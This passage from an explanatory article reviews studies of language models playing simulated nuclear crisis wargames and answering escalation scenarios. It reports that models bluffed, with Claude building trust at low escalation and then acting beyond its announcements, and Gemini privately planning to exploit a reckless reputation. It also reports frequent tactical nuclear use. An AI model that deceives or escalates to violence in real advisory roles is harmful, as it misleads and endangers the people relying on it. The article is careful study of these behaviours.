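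There were very few games. If deadlines made no difference, Claude's eight wins would still fall this heavily among the games without deadlines about 3 per cent of the time. The scenarios also had different stories. In two of those with deadlines, the model's country or government faced destruction, while those without deadlines were about allies and rising powers. Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the deadline's effect from the story's. Still, the results suggest that a model's restraint in one setting is weak evidence of restraint in another.

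### Deception and reading the opponent

Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time at low levels of escalation. In the middle range, where nuclear demonstrations and threats begin, 70 per cent of its actions went further than it had announced. Its opponents had come to rely on its announcements at low levels and so misjudged what it would do at higher ones.

The simulation also sometimes replaced a model's nuclear-level action with a more extreme one and told only that model. No model ever told its opponent that the escalation was an accident, although the prompts raised that option. After one accident, Gemini wrote privately that it would use its new reputation for recklessness to hold on to its gains.

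Payne calls this deception spontaneous, which is only partly right. Nobody told the models to lie, but the rules required an announcement and a secret action on every turn, and required the models to assess how far the opponent believed them. A player would soon see that bluffing could be useful. The models' written reasons may not show what produced their choices, but Claude's actions fit a strategy of building trust and then exploiting it.

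The models could also predict their opponents' actions, though the measure of accuracy is loose. Claude's forecasts were within 50 points of the opponent's action 66 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 51 per cent for Gemini. All eleven conventional actions lie between 3 and 100 on Payne's scale, so a player who always predicted 50 would be within 50 points of all of them.

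The models' written assessments are better evidence of reasoning. Claude concluded that GPT-5.2 was bluffing because it often failed to carry out its threats. This was correct until GPT-5.2 faced a deadline. In one game, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 of 12 and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint to mean its resolve was weakening. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won. In another game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's false alarms might hide a real attack, but still predicted only a threat. Human leaders have made the same mistake, as Israel's head of military intelligence did in 1973.

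### How often the models used nuclear weapons

Payne reports that 95 per cent of the games involved the use of tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons and that 76 per cent reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. The 95 per cent figure counts every action ranked at or above a limited nuclear strike. Two of those actions are only threats against cities, so the share of games with an actual strike may be lower. In one 40-turn game between two copies of GPT-5.2, neither went further than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons.

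All-out nuclear war occurred three times, but only Gemini chose it deliberately, and only once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser nuclear action, and the accident rule raised it to the maximum. In one of them, GPT-5.2 had chosen strikes it described as "strictly limited to military targets". The online essay *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* takes its title from this two-to-one ratio and questions the accident rule, which could only make actions more extreme.

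Some press accounts confused these numbers. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reports that opponents de-escalated 25 per cent of the time after an enemy used nuclear weapons. In Payne's paper, that figure covers all nuclear-level actions, including announcements that a state is considering using nuclear weapons. After actions at or above the level of a limited strike, opponents de-escalated 18 per cent of the time, or 14 per cent in a separate count of 28 cases.

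No model chose any of the eight options that conceded something, from a symbolic gesture to surrender, in any of the 21 games, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model chose was returning all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which made up 6.9 per cent of choices.

### What the game rewarded

Payne finds the absence of concessions "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming". The scoring explains at least part of it. After each turn, the side that had escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions. Threats against cities gained much less territory until one side had used a nuclear weapon, so both sides had a reason to use one. A game could end in conquest, surrender or mutual destruction, or at a time limit, but not in a treaty. The prompts didn't spell out the scoring rule, but the models could see the balance of territory change.

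The prompts pushed in the same direction. One warned that allies would defect if the player backed down. Another said that an enemy was about to launch a nuclear attack and that success required "decisive nuclear action". In one game, Claude questioned that account, noting significant gaps in the intelligence. It began by pulling its forces back and eventually won.

In another scenario, two countries competed for rare earth minerals, and whichever held more territory after 15 turns would win all the mining rights. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn. It reasoned that there was "no future turn to recover", used a tactical nuclear weapon against Claude's forces and won the game. This was a good move under the rules. A real government that used a nuclear weapon to win mining rights would soon face retaliation, the loss of its allies and the contempt of much of the world, but the game's scoring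 included none of these consequences.

Payne's win rates therefore measure how well the models played this game, and skill at it might even be a drawback in a real adviser. The simulations show that language models can bluff, keep track of an opponent's reputation and connect their moves to a goal, which is evidence that they can reason strategically to some extent. The simulations provide much less evidence about whether the models would recognise that a goal isn't worth a nuclear war.

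In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, directly changed the goals of AI players running two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute. When the players set their own agendas, they avoided war, even after one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. League and Dawson then told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

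League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their players could also write their own moves, whereas Payne's chose from a menu, and League and Dawson say they don't know which difference mattered. They propose a few hundred runs of one model, varying the goal and the kind of move separately. If the goal is the main cause, a government could get very different advice from the same model by changing one sentence about the government's goal.

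### Newer models and repeated questions

Later tests have mostly found the same sensitivity to framing. A 2025 follow-up to Rivera's study found similar escalation in 12 newer models, including GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) simulated a dispute over Greenland and found that all eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, escalated more when the instructions stressed coercion. The study counted economic pressure and harsh language as escalation, as well as military moves. Kimi K2.6 escalated most and Claude Opus 4.7 least.

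People also escalate in games. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) compared models with human participants in simulated international crises and found that both generally chose more severe actions in the second round than in the first. League and Dawson note that wargames encourage human players to act more than they would in reality. Nobody played Payne's game with human leaders on both sides, so it can't show that people would have used fewer nuclear weapons under the same rules.

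Jensen and colleagues asked models single questions instead of having them play against an opponent. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, about half of them on escalation and the rest on arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. Eight models answered every version of each scenario five times, producing about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, each model chose nuclear use less than 2 per cent of the time and nuclear threats between 8 and 22 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose nuclear use, although its predecessor had done so in 86 per cent of its games in Payne's study.

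Part of the difference from Payne's 95 per cent comes from counting answers instead of games. Payne's games had about 31 choices each. If each choice had an independent 2 per cent chance of being nuclear use, 47 per cent of games would include it at least once. The rest may come from the scoring, the opponent or the models.

On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. That difference was larger than the effect of adding sentences that urged a nuclear strike, which raised the rate by at most 8 percentage points. Jensen and colleagues don't call the difference between countries a bias, because countries have different nuclear policies and the scenarios have no correct answers.

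The models often gave different answers to the same prompt, which is more worrying for a government. All five answers matched for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. For 24 per cent, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A president would be unlikely to keep an adviser who switched between a blockade and a nuclear threat when asked the same question again, though Jensen and colleagues didn't test how consistent human experts are.

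None of these studies isolates the effect of model size, because the models they compare also differ in training. Extra compute at inference could make the advice look steadier, since a staff could take the most common of a thousand answers, but it wouldn't remove an error that every run shares. League and Dawson compare this to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale. To detect the error, the staff would need something outside the model to compare the advice with, and there are few real cases of decisions about nuclear war.
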